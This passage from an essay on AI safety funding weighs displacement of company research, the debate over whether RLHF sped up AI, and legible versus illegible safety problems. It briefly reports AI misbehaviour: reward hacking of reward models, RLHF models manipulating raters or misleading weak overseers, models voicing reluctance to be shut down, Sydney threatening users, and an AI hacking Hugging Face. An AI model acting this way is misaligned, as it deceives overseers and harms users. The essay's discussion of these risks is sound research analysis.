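| Preference learning | one person, one system | 1 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Interpretability: making a system's reasoning understandable | one person, one system | 8 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Agent foundations: the theory of agents and decisions | no people, one system | 3 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning: training systems that interact | no people, many systems | 2 | 5, 4, 0 |
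| Computational social choice: using algorithms to make group decisions | many people, one system | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Accountability: making AI systems and their owners answerable | many people, many systems | 8 | 8, 7, 5 |

Critch's helpfulness scores did not depend only on how neglected an area was. He gave agent foundations, the most neglected area in the table, only 3 because he thought people could also use its results to build harmful systems. He gave interpretability 8, even though he expected it to become much less neglected as companies paid for work that would help developers build products faster.

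The descriptions of people and systems come from a framework in Critch and Krueger (2020). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* treats the use of AI as people delegating tasks to AI systems, and distinguishes cases by how many people and systems are involved. When one person delegates to one system, that person needs to understand it, instruct it and keep control of it. Instruction-following research mostly helps people instruct the system. A company or government can count as one person if its members agree well enough about what they want.

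Critch and Krueger argue that delegation will become more complicated. If one developer learns to control a very powerful system, other people will want a share of that control, and the developer's own staff may disagree about how to use it. The developer can sell copies for profit, while competitors try to build their own systems. Soon many people are delegating to many systems, which affect one another in ways nobody designed. Critch and Krueger compare this to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in prices, even though each algorithm could have been following its owner's instructions.

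Critch and Krueger also give the case for optimism. Countries agreed to ban the chemicals destroying the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and people with well-behaved AI systems might reach similar agreements. They do not predict which outcome is more likely, but think it is wise to study the many-person problem before it becomes urgent. They still call aligning one system with one person the "first and simplest prerequisite" for safe AI, because the harder cases will probably go badly without it.

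Critch believes preference learning has a low *V* as well as a high *d*. He expects companies to use it to model customers just well enough to sell them products and show them ads they will click on. He expects accountability and social choice to have a higher *V* and an effect on companies that could make *d* negative. A company can resist a demand for fairness or transparency by saying nobody knows how to meet it, but that excuse is much weaker if the methods already exist. Outside research can thus make regulation more likely, and regulation can force companies to spend more on the same problem.

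Paul Christiano questioned whether the many-person problem needs so much separate research. He told Critch in a comment that a company or government could control its AI with the same methods as an individual, and that systems representing different people could take part in existing markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everyone more power to pursue their own aims doesn't make society healthier and might make it collapse sooner. He thought developers should design systems to fit into society from the start by making them transparent and visibly fair. If Christiano is right, better instruction-following also helps groups govern themselves, which raises its *V*. But instruction-following can improve for years without doing much about the danger that worries Critch most, if his objection holds.

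### Christiano's case for early work

Christiano and Critch returned to the subject when discussing a story by Critch in which trillion-dollar technology companies try and fail to make their AI systems do what they want. Christiano took Critch to be saying that a few more researchers would hardly change the outcome when such rich companies were already trying so hard, and he gave four replies.

1. Companies will work on these problems eventually but were not doing much yet, so a few people could make a large proportional difference.
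2. If a huge investment is coming, early research and training have an unusually large effect, because it is hard to expand a field very quickly.
3. AI may advance so fast that companies can't solve the problems in time unless somebody has already worked out what to do.
4. Many customers will be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that seems to do a good job, satisfies the board and passes the best audits people can carry out. Commercial incentives may therefore fail to make AI safe enough.

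Of these replies, the claim that companies were doing little has held up worst. Companies now advertise and compete on how reliably their models follow instructions. The replies about early work and fast progress concern timing, so they can hold even if companies would eventually do all the same research. They are strongest for problems that companies have barely begun to study.

The point about satisfied customers holds regardless of timing, because companies have little reason to fix faults that buyers never notice. Outside research on detecting these faults displaces little company research, no matter how much companies spend on faults that customers can see. The foundation could therefore accept that *d* is high for most instruction-following research and still fund some of it.

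Critch answered that Christiano had misread his advice, which was meant for newcomers. If "another Paul" came along who cared about preventing human extinction, Critch thought that person would achieve more by studying interactions among many people and systems. He did not want Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields, since technology companies still needed people to do alignment work. He would reconsider if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted, which he did not expect.

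This narrows the disagreement. An experienced researcher who changes fields gives up skills that took years to acquire, while a newcomer loses much less. A foundation is also deciding where to spend its next dollar, so Critch's advice applies more directly to the foundation than to the researchers it already supports. But his answer does not address the issue of satisfied customers. It shows that the next researcher should avoid work that companies are doing well, but companies may not be doing some alignment work well.

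Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with Critch that companies have strong incentives to make AI do what they want. Mainly for that reason, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI systems pursuing the wrong aims at only 10 percent, even without special efforts by people concerned about humanity's long-term future. But he disagreed with Critch's ranking because he was much more optimistic that governments and other institutions would handle the remaining problems adequately.

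Shah's estimate is close to Baumann's 90 percent chance of success, which Baumann took as a reason to work on other things. But a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is still very high. Research that reduced it by one hundredth, from 10 to 9.9 percent, would have one chance in a thousand of preventing the catastrophe. Whether that makes it the best use of money depends on how large the other risks are and how easily money can reduce them, and people who agree about company incentives can still disagree about both.

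### Choosing work that companies would skip

Cotra faced the neglectedness objection because her proposal sounded so commercial. She wanted researchers to take models with more knowledge of a subject than some people have and make those models as helpful as possible. GPT-3, for example, was trained on a lot of medical writing but tended to answer health questions as a random internet user would. A company that sold health advice would want to fix this.

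Cotra proposed choosing problems that a business would avoid. In a method she called "sandwiching", experts first train a model to do something difficult, such as writing computer code. Researchers then try to get equally good results with trainers who can't program, perhaps by having other models explain the code to them. A business would see no point in this, since it could keep paying the programmers. But it is practice for a time when AI systems know more than any available expert and people still have to judge their work. Cotra also wanted general methods that would work on much larger models, whereas companies often prefer a quick solution for the product they are selling.

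She estimated that all projects using human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. Most commercial money went into making models larger or into specialized products such as self-driving cars. These were guesses from 2021, and spending has surely changed since then, but the advice to look for useful projects that a profit-seeking company would consider unnecessarily hard will stay useful longer than the figures.

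Cotra also doubted that the field with the fewest people is always the best one to join. In her view, the value of joining a field often rises at first as more people enter it and falls only later. The first person has nobody to learn from, nobody to hire and no audience to persuade. Practical alignment research still seemed to her to be in the early stage, when value rises as people join. Research on value questions may be in that stage now, in which case its neglect makes the foundation's money harder to use well.

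A September 2026 version of the argument makes a much weaker case for outside funding. It starts from the same model, in which companies fund safety until another dollar would earn more in capabilities, and its conclusion is that commercially useful safety research has roughly zero counterfactual impact. This would apply to company employees who train models not to take harmful actions and to outsiders who do similar work. On this view, somebody else would have done the work, and a donor who pays for it mostly saves the company money. Even so, the resulting harm is small, because companies' safety budgets are small.

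If outside research is a perfect substitute for a company's own, outside funding displaces company spending dollar for dollar. Suppose a company wants $100 million of research in total and doesn't care who pays. If outsiders provide $10 million, the company provides $90 million. Outside money adds nothing to the total until it exceeds $100 million. In practice, outside research is an imperfect substitute. A company may not hear of an outside result, may not trust it, or may need months to adapt it to its own models, so it cuts its own spending by less than outsiders contribute.

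The argument applies much less to research that helps prevent human extinction but does little for a company's reputation or legal safety. Some companies may spend more on preventing catastrophes than profit alone would justify. Who does the work also matters, because researchers who care only about good test results might hide a fault in a way that leaves the model deceptive.

The last exception can change the result considerably. Suppose the company's research would have been only half as useful for preventing catastrophes as the foundation's. At a displacement rate of 0.8, each outside dollar then replaces 80 cents of company research, which is worth 40 cents by the foundation's standard. The net value is 0.6*V* instead of 0.2*V*, before subtracting any harm from the freed money. But the foundation would need good evidence that its research is twice as useful, because almost every funder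 would like to believe this about its own work.

Displacement can also rise quickly. According to the September argument, effort in general tends to rise and fall with visible warning signs, and companies' commercial interest in safety grew sharply after an AI system hacked the company Hugging Face. In the example with four projects, this would be like the return on the 10 percent project rising to 16 percent. The company would now fund that project itself, so a grant that would have added $1 million of research a year earlier would add nothing. A foundation that plans grants over five years has to guess which problems will still look unprofitable when the five years end.

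### When the same result comes sooner

So far the model treats displaced research as worthless, but the foundation may at least get the result earlier. Suppose outside work brings a result forward by *m* months, and let *b* be the good that each displaced dollar does for every month gained. A displaced dollar is then worth *bm* − *h*, and the net value of an outside dollar becomes

*V*(1 − *d*) + *d*(*bm* − *h*)

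Suppose having a result a year early is worth a fifth as much as having one that would otherwise never exist. At a displacement rate of 0.8, and with *h* left out, a grant that brings its result forward by a year is worth 0.36*V* per dollar, compared with 0.2*V* if the timing makes no difference. Bringing it forward by two months raises the value only to about 0.23*V*.

Both lengths of time are realistic. Christiano led an OpenAI project that used human feedback to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, and Stiennon and colleagues published it in 2020. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that without him nobody would have produced a similar paper of the same scale and quality for another year or so. Under the September 2026 argument, donors should be wary of funding safety work that an AI company might produce by itself within a couple of months.

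Starting a long project a year earlier can be worth more than getting a single result a year earlier. A commenter on *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* objected that Baumann assumed later researchers could divide the work among themselves. If they can, a rich company can make up for a late start by hiring more people. But suppose a solution requires five steps, each taking a year and depending on the one before. Researchers who start in 2027 finish in 2032, and those who start in 2029 finish in 2034 however much money they have. Early funding then makes the solution arrive sooner, which later funding cannot do. This is the best case for Christiano's view that early work has an unusually large effect.

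The extra time is useful only if powerful AI systems aren't released earlier as well. A method for controlling such systems does more good if it arrives a year before them than a year after. But if companies release products as soon as they are reliable enough, as Critch assumes, a reliability method that arrives a year early brings the release forward too. To gain time, the foundation would have to fund results that don't make the product ready to sell sooner.

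## Whether RLHF research was capabilities work

RLHF is the best-documented case of safety research that made a product ready to sell. Researchers worried about dangerous AI developed it, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which now has about a billion users. People who share those worries still disagree about whether the work did more good than harm, partly because they are asking four different questions.

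1. Did RLHF make models more capable, or only easier to use?
2. Did it bring in investment that sped up AI development?
3. Would somebody else have done it soon anyway?
4. Did it help later safety research?

Whether RLHF research made models more capable, whether it drew money into AI, and whether it was worth doing are separate questions. A technique that adds nothing to a model's knowledge can still attract billions of dollars, and research that speeds up AI can still be worth doing if safety researchers gain enough from it.

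### From safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015 and described its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, then train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people may be unable to judge what a very capable system is doing, and the system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 raised the more mundane objection that human judgments cost too much to train on. Christiano worked on RLHF to show that the basic method was practical, so that people would start working on its deeper problems.

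Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The first project, a collaboration with DeepMind, went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who also joined in 2017, started a larger language-model team in 2018, which completed its first RLHF project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of his colleagues then turned it into InstructGPT.

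ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman recalled that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test it. The company had finished training GPT-4 that August and found GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, full of flaws by comparison. He expected the excitement to come with GPT-4 in March 2023, and saw ChatGPT mainly as a way to get the computing infrastructure working first.

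### Christiano's defense

Christiano published his defense in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. His main argument was that researchers need to fix basic problems before they can make much progress on harder ones. Few people will listen to a proposal for controlling a deceptive superintelligence if nobody has tried the obvious fix for a model that ignores requests. Building that fix also produces evidence, because safety researchers learn more about how RLHF will eventually fail by watching a real system than by arguing about it. Christiano thought they were taking weak arguments too seriously.

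More ambitious methods use the same parts as RLHF. In "debate", two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who may be able to assess answers that would otherwise be too difficult. The developer still has to train the systems on the judge's expensive decisions, which is what RLHF researchers learned to do. Christiano added that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. In Christiano's experience, people can make complicated methods work by taking small steps.

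He considered the commercial effect small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies could fix the obvious problems with cruder tricks. RLHF would matter more to profits as models improved, but companies would also become more certain to develop it themselves. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public rejects new ones.

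Christiano's last argument concerned an overhang, a stock of unused potential that people might later exploit all at once. Without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and invest less in it. Once they realized their mistake, investment would rise faster from a lower starting point. If withholding RLHF delayed AI by four weeks, but companies later made up three of them by spending more quickly, the world would gain one week and get a more abrupt change. Christiano expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, so he valued extra time at that stage more than extra time in 2018.

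Events in 2022 support part of this argument. GPT-3.5 had existed since the beginning of the year, yet most people took little notice until ChatGPT made it easy to try, and then interest rose quickly. Even OpenAI misjudged how much people would like it. It is much harder to say whether a longer wait would have produced a larger jump, because companies can't instantly build data centers or train engineers to make up for lost years. The argument also assumes that society would do little with the extra time. One commenter suggested that people could use it to decide not to rush at all. Christiano later wrote that so little work on reducing AI risk was happening in a typical week of 2018 that losing a week did not matter much.

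### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted his essay, was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF mattered little to profits. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he regarded as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

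Christiano first replied that this gave ChatGPT too much credit. He argued that if every important event is credited with $10 billion, little is left for GPT-3 or Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the total soon far exceeds the investment being explained. Habryka then worked through his estimate.

Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that it could vary by about 50 percent from year to year, or $100–250 billion, and attributed half of that variation to how well AI products were doing. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20 percent of the product-related variation, which seemed reasonable to him for by far the biggest AI product in years. Christiano agreed once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, since $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5 percent in the total. He also withdrew part of his objection about adding up effects. If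 yearly investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each contribute a standard deviation of $10 billion, because the total variance is the sum of their variances.

Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. For each of four large companies to spend $50 billion, at $300,000 per employee plus twice that on equipment, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI. He thought $50 billion was more likely for all the major companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives a total of $150 billion. If the $10 billion figure for ChatGPT is right, it is nearly 7 percent of this smaller total, which makes ChatGPT more important than the original estimate implied.

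The two men came to agree about the money but still disagreed about how much time was lost. The last row of this table follows from the two rows above it, though neither man put it this way.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | about $10 billion | about $10 billion |
| Effect of this money on progress towards AGI, compared with other AI investment | no adjustment | 3–5 times as large |
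| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of the credit | small | at least half |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of RLHF | days | at least 4–8 weeks |

Most of the gap in the third row comes from the adjustment in the second. Christiano thought a 2–5 percent increase in total investment could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Multiplying one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range. Habryka adjusted the figure because he expected much of the new money to go to companies trying to build AGI, and he had long guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications sped up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on trying to build it. He called this number a random guess. He also allowed that higher spending might last and that there was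 a small chance ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

The fourth row matters just as much. If RLHF deserves a tenth of the credit for ChatGPT, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks falls to between 17 hours and three days. He later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. At 0.3 percent, that is about four days over three and a half years. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10.

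Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half in February 2023, after reading that it had become the fastest-growing consumer product in history. Apart from this estimate, which was in weeks, he worried that more companies were competing to build AGI, with Microsoft and Google both investing heavily, and he expected regulation to become harder. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more, and that a sudden wave of AI products might make the public demand regulation. The recent campaigns over AI in American elections suggest that the public has noticed, but it is still unclear whether regulation will arrive before it is needed.

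### More capable or easier to use

Besides RLHF, ChatGPT had a better underlying model than GPT-3, called GPT-3.5, and a free, convenient chat window. Christiano therefore preferred to compare two models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both came from GPT-3.5, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning against a reward model only for the second. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the second was a real but modest improvement. A developer who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed that the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another user, who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT much better at conversation.

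Both models in this comparison were trained with human feedback. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate model answers that people had rated highly, without using a reward model or the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. The modest difference between the models therefore shows how much the last step of RLHF added, which may be much less than the total benefit of training on people's judgments.

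John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described a similar alternative to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. He thought an outsider able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting answers it might never produce itself. People would have had to edit the model's own answers over several rounds, which "looks a bit more like RL". This account supports Christiano's claim that ChatGPT didn't need RLHF in the narrow sense, but the substitute Schulman describes still depends on human feedback about the model's behavior.

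He also gave a reason for ChatGPT's success that had little to do with the algorithm. Raters had found it confusing to decide what counted as a helpful completion of a text. They had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so they gave more consistent feedback and the model developed a more coherent personality. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Schulman and Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, but was easier to use and did more of what people wanted.

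Two months after Christiano's essay, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided stronger evidence on raw ability. It compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The average score was 73.7 percent before and 74.0 percent after, though scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability to pass exams came mainly from its original training. Such questions measure knowledge well but are a poor test of what RLHF is for. Their format makes clear to a text-predicting model exactly what kind of answer to give, whereas the model has to work that out when a customer types a vague request.

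One commenter on Christiano's essay guessed that RLHF may have mattered more for preventing bad answers than for producing good ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) supports this guess. It compared a model trained with RLHF to one trained only to imitate good answers. On requests that tested helpfulness, evaluators preferred the RLHF model 44 percent of the time and the other model 30 percent. On requests that tested harmlessness, they preferred the RLHF model 62 percent of the time and the other model 5 percent. An average of test scores would hide much of this difference, although a large company may care more about its chatbot's worst answers than its average ones.

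Habryka thought he had found a real example in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the best available substitute had produced an "economically unviable" product, and RLHF had determined whether a company could sell its chatbot. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those had been through RLHF either. Habryka offered to bet that more imitation training alone would still leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT.

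Sydney is weak evidence for either side, because nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained it. According to Schulman's later account, OpenAI's first attempts to adapt GPT-4 used everything it had built for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning, and the results were sometimes amazing but still sometimes "pretty unhinged". A powerful new model could therefore behave badly even with RLHF, so Sydney's behavior does not prove that Microsoft left it out.

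The gains from this kind of training also kept growing. By May 2024 the latest GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, which means people would prefer its answers in about 64 percent of comparisons between the two. Schulman attributed most of the improvement to post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on text. Post-training includes RLHF but also better data and other kinds of tuning, and he did not say how much RLHF contributed.

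If "capabilities work" means any research that makes AI more useful, RLHF clearly counts. Christiano made the narrower claim that RLHF did little to increase the abilities that make AI dangerous, and that it sped up their development mainly by making AI more profitable. The exam scores fit that claim fairly well for the models of 2023. They do not support his view that RLHF was unimportant to profits, because a company can earn a lot by making existing knowledge easier to use.

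### Whether others would have done it soon

Habryka observed that no other capabilities-focused company had set up its own RLHF team between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a gap he put at a year and a half. (It was actually about two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.) He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano named Schulman as someone who would have done RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's involvement, since Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

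People have since learned more about what other companies were doing. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, just before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. Google had already built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA. Schulman remembered them as good at conversation but aimed more at entertainment, such as playing a character, than at practical work like rewriting code. OpenAI would release GPT-4 in March 2023.

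All this suggests that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, something similar would have appeared within months. If ChatGPT raised AI investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect three and a half months later, then the early release added only about $2.9 billion. Christiano had argued in the original exchange that it would be more reasonable to ask how many dollars moved forward and by how much time.

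But a world without ChatGPT is different from a world without RLHF research. To know what would have happened without the OpenAI safety team's work, one would need to find what Habryka asked for, a company that developed RLHF for language models without learning it from OpenAI. Claude and GPT-4 don't qualify, because both came from people who already had the results of that work.

Profitable ideas can also go unused for years. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, Schulman believes that a few people with full hindsight could have built a model as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, profit-seeking companies missed a very valuable product for about four years. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, but the example is still a reason not to assume that companies will quickly find every profitable idea. Habryka remembered Christiano making a similar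 assumption before ChatGPT, that if RLHF were holding back sales, more people interested in capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka admitted he might be misremembering, and Christiano said his position had always been that RLHF would happen sooner or later.

### Important and inevitable

Another commenter argued that either other people would have developed RLHF anyway, in which case Christiano's work made no difference, or they would not have, in which case he was responsible for making AI more profitable. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. He added that responsibility for a harm does not make the whole project harmful, because the harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

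Suppose the research made RLHF available two years early, and both safety researchers and companies could use it during that time. If the monthly benefit and harm stayed constant, gaining two years instead of one would double the net benefit or net harm, but would not change which was larger. A defender of RLHF therefore has to show that the benefits were large in the months when the harm was small, not only that RLHF came early.

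Christiano's team worked on RLHF before it was "a big deal commercially", and he expected companies to have caught up by the time it was. The best case for his position is that companies would have developed RLHF by the middle of 2022 without his team. ChatGPT could then have come out on the same day, but safety researchers would have lost several years of work with the method. If companies would have taken until 2024, his team's work also brought commercial use forward by two years, and Habryka's estimates become relevant.

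Ajeya Cotra guessed that the team's 2020 paper on summarization would have appeared about a year later without Christiano, which fits the favorable case. A similar paper in late 2021 would still have come out a year before ChatGPT. But her guess is about a single paper, and each of OpenAI's projects built on the same group's earlier ones.

### What safety researchers gained

An early start on RLHF was useful only if researchers could build on it. Christiano wanted to move quickly from RLHF to debate and to breaking hard questions into parts that people could judge. He expected these methods to start working in interesting ways on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 and began working only on later models. He considered this the most compelling argument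 against his work's impact, because safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited smaller models.

The research still had some benefit. People learned how to collect ratings and train large models on them, and the first language-model project gave OpenAI software for further experiments. Christiano also valued being able to test fears about AI on working systems. Researchers could, for instance, train a model with deliberately weak overseers and see whether it learned to mislead them. He thought that if a model behaved well for a long time and then misled its overseers, most machine-learning researchers would be persuaded that a stronger system might do the same to stronger overseers. A critic compared this to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Christiano replied that a weak model fooling a weak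 overseer poses no comparable risk of escape, and that the risks and benefits of experiments with real risks should be weighed separately.

Some safety researchers thought RLHF had made alignment harder. They argued that a model that only predicts text has no reason to steer the conversation towards a particular result, while a model rewarded for pleasing people might learn to manipulate them. Christiano accepted a simple version of this concern: a model trained by RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get a high rating, whereas a model that imitates a person will not deliberately do things that person wouldn't do. But he thought the larger claims lacked evidence. Critics pointed to research at Anthropic in which RLHF models were more likely to say they did not want to be shut down. Another commenter noted that sufficiently large models without RLHF had shown much the same behavior.

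Christiano thought the strongest case against people like him was their part in training language models at all, rather than their work on RLHF. But Dario Amodei has since said, in a conversation with Anthropic's other founders, that the whole reason for scaling up language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah, another founder, added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI trends. If Amodei's account is right, RLHF research encouraged OpenAI to build GPT-3 as well as helping it to sell ChatGPT. Habryka's calculation leaves this out, though he thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Larger models would surely have come at some point, but if wanting to use RLHF made OpenAI start even a few months sooner, that could easily matter more than the few days Christiano estimated.

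### From human ratings to checkable answers

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, explained why RLHF could improve models only so far. In comments that Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy stressed that a reward model predicts what looks good to people instead of checking whether a problem is solved. If training goes on too long, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers have to stop before that happens, so they can't make the language model much better just by training it longer.

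Developers avoided this problem by giving models tasks with answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and computer code. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 for answering 77 and 0 for anything else. The model tries many problems several times each, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes runs that repeat the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Models trained this way learn to break problems into steps and correct themselves.

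OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) were the first successful models of this kind. Karpathy, quoted by Willison in 2025, attributed most of that year's progress in capabilities to companies "chewing through the overhang" of the new method. Models stayed about the same size while the reinforcement learning runs became much longer. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, likewise found that reasoning models dominated the year's development.

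Developers made their largest gains in reasoning by replacing the reward model with a program that checks answers, which confirms that the ratings themselves were not the main route to stronger reasoning. But RLHF research may have done a harm that neither Christiano nor Habryka included in his estimates. Lambert calls RLHF the precursor of the new method, which works in much the same way apart from the source of the reward. By 2024 several companies had people and software for reinforcement learning on large language models because they had been doing RLHF. If that experience led to reasoning models sooner, RLHF research did contribute to the abilities that make AI more dangerous.

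How much RLHF research contributed to reasoning models is uncertain. Rewarding a system for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers were already training language models on their own correct solutions in 2022. Lambert reports signs that the method became practical only with the stronger models of about 2024. If model strength was the obstacle, earlier experience with RLHF saved companies some engineering time but did not determine when reasoning models appeared. Companies still use a lot of RLHF to train reasoning models, because no program can check qualities such as whether an explanation is clear.

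### Similar research today

Companies now copy one another much faster than they did when Christiano was at OpenAI. Three years passed between the first RLHF project on language models and ChatGPT, and Habryka could still find no independent team. R1 came four months after o1, and Lambert lists more than 20 further reports on reasoning models from 2025. A foundation that pays for a commercially useful training method today will probably bring it forward by months at most, so both the harm and the benefit are likely to be much smaller than they were for RLHF.

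Habryka's and Christiano's figures give a rough idea of the harm. If companies spent the whole value of a $10 million grant on capabilities, that would be a thousandth of ChatGPT's $10 billion. It would bring AGI forward by 10 to 40 minutes on Christiano's estimate and by 80 to 160 minutes on Habryka's. The grant could do much more harm if it led to another product like ChatGPT, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that would only about double these figures. People who oppose the grant because it speeds up AI would need to show that its benefit is worth less than a few hours of delay.

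The research may not be difficult to justify if a company was about to get the same result. The history of RLHF suggests asking what safety researchers would do with the months gained by having the result sooner, and whether their current models are strong enough for that work. In 2017, Christiano had a good answer to the first question but a wrong one to the second. He asked for an argument that each RLHF project addresses an important failure, such as disasters too rare to appear in training data or wrong answers that human judges can't detect, and never claimed that all RLHF research helps. A better way to train models on ratings that people already give reliably would improve the product but wouldn't meet his standard.

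## Whether fixing visible faults speeds up risky deployment

Suppose a company has trained a powerful model but won't release it because it sometimes helps people make biological weapons. Fixing this wouldn't make the model more capable, but it may remove the company's only reason for waiting. Any faults the company hasn't noticed would then reach the public sooner. When Habryka estimated how much RLHF sped up AI, he counted the money that a popular product attracted, but this harm could come from research that attracted none.

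### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, put the argument in general terms in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release a system, or let others release one, until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may well release a system, or allow its release, without a solution. Most problems are somewhere in between.

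One of Dai's examples of a legible problem is AI helping terrorists build bioweapons. He was reluctant to give an illegible example because he thought most readers would either not understand it or deny that it was a problem. A few days later, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he wrote that most people still overlook whether AI systems are good at philosophy. People may come to rely on AI systems to do safety research or to work out what is worth wanting, and may not be able to tell a bad philosophical argument from a good one. A company seems unlikely to postpone a product over this.

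Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely, because it leaves less time for the illegible problems. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders will then wait for a solution before release. A project can therefore go from helpful to harmful. Researchers working on an obscure problem may do good until somebody convinces company leaders that it matters. After that, solving it brings the release closer, and Dai thinks the researchers should consider moving to something else.

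He arrived at this argument while wondering why it bothered him that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. One commenter thought Carlsmith's case showed what was wrong with the argument. The commenter argued that Anthropic would hardly delay a model because the document describing how the model should behave was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

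Dai answered a similar objection by saying that people could restrict the argument to problems that are likely to delay a release. The narrower argument is more convincing, but it leaves out much of the research that companies pay for. Companies already sell assistants that often miss one of several requirements in a request, so reducing these errors doesn't lead companies to release anything they were holding back.

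### How strong the barrier is

Another commenter doubted what he called the "halt assumption", that powerful people will stop AI development if they can see unsolved problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Others noted that software companies have long released unfinished products because they can fix them later over the internet. One expected competition to force companies to release a system even if their leaders knew it had a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic fault.

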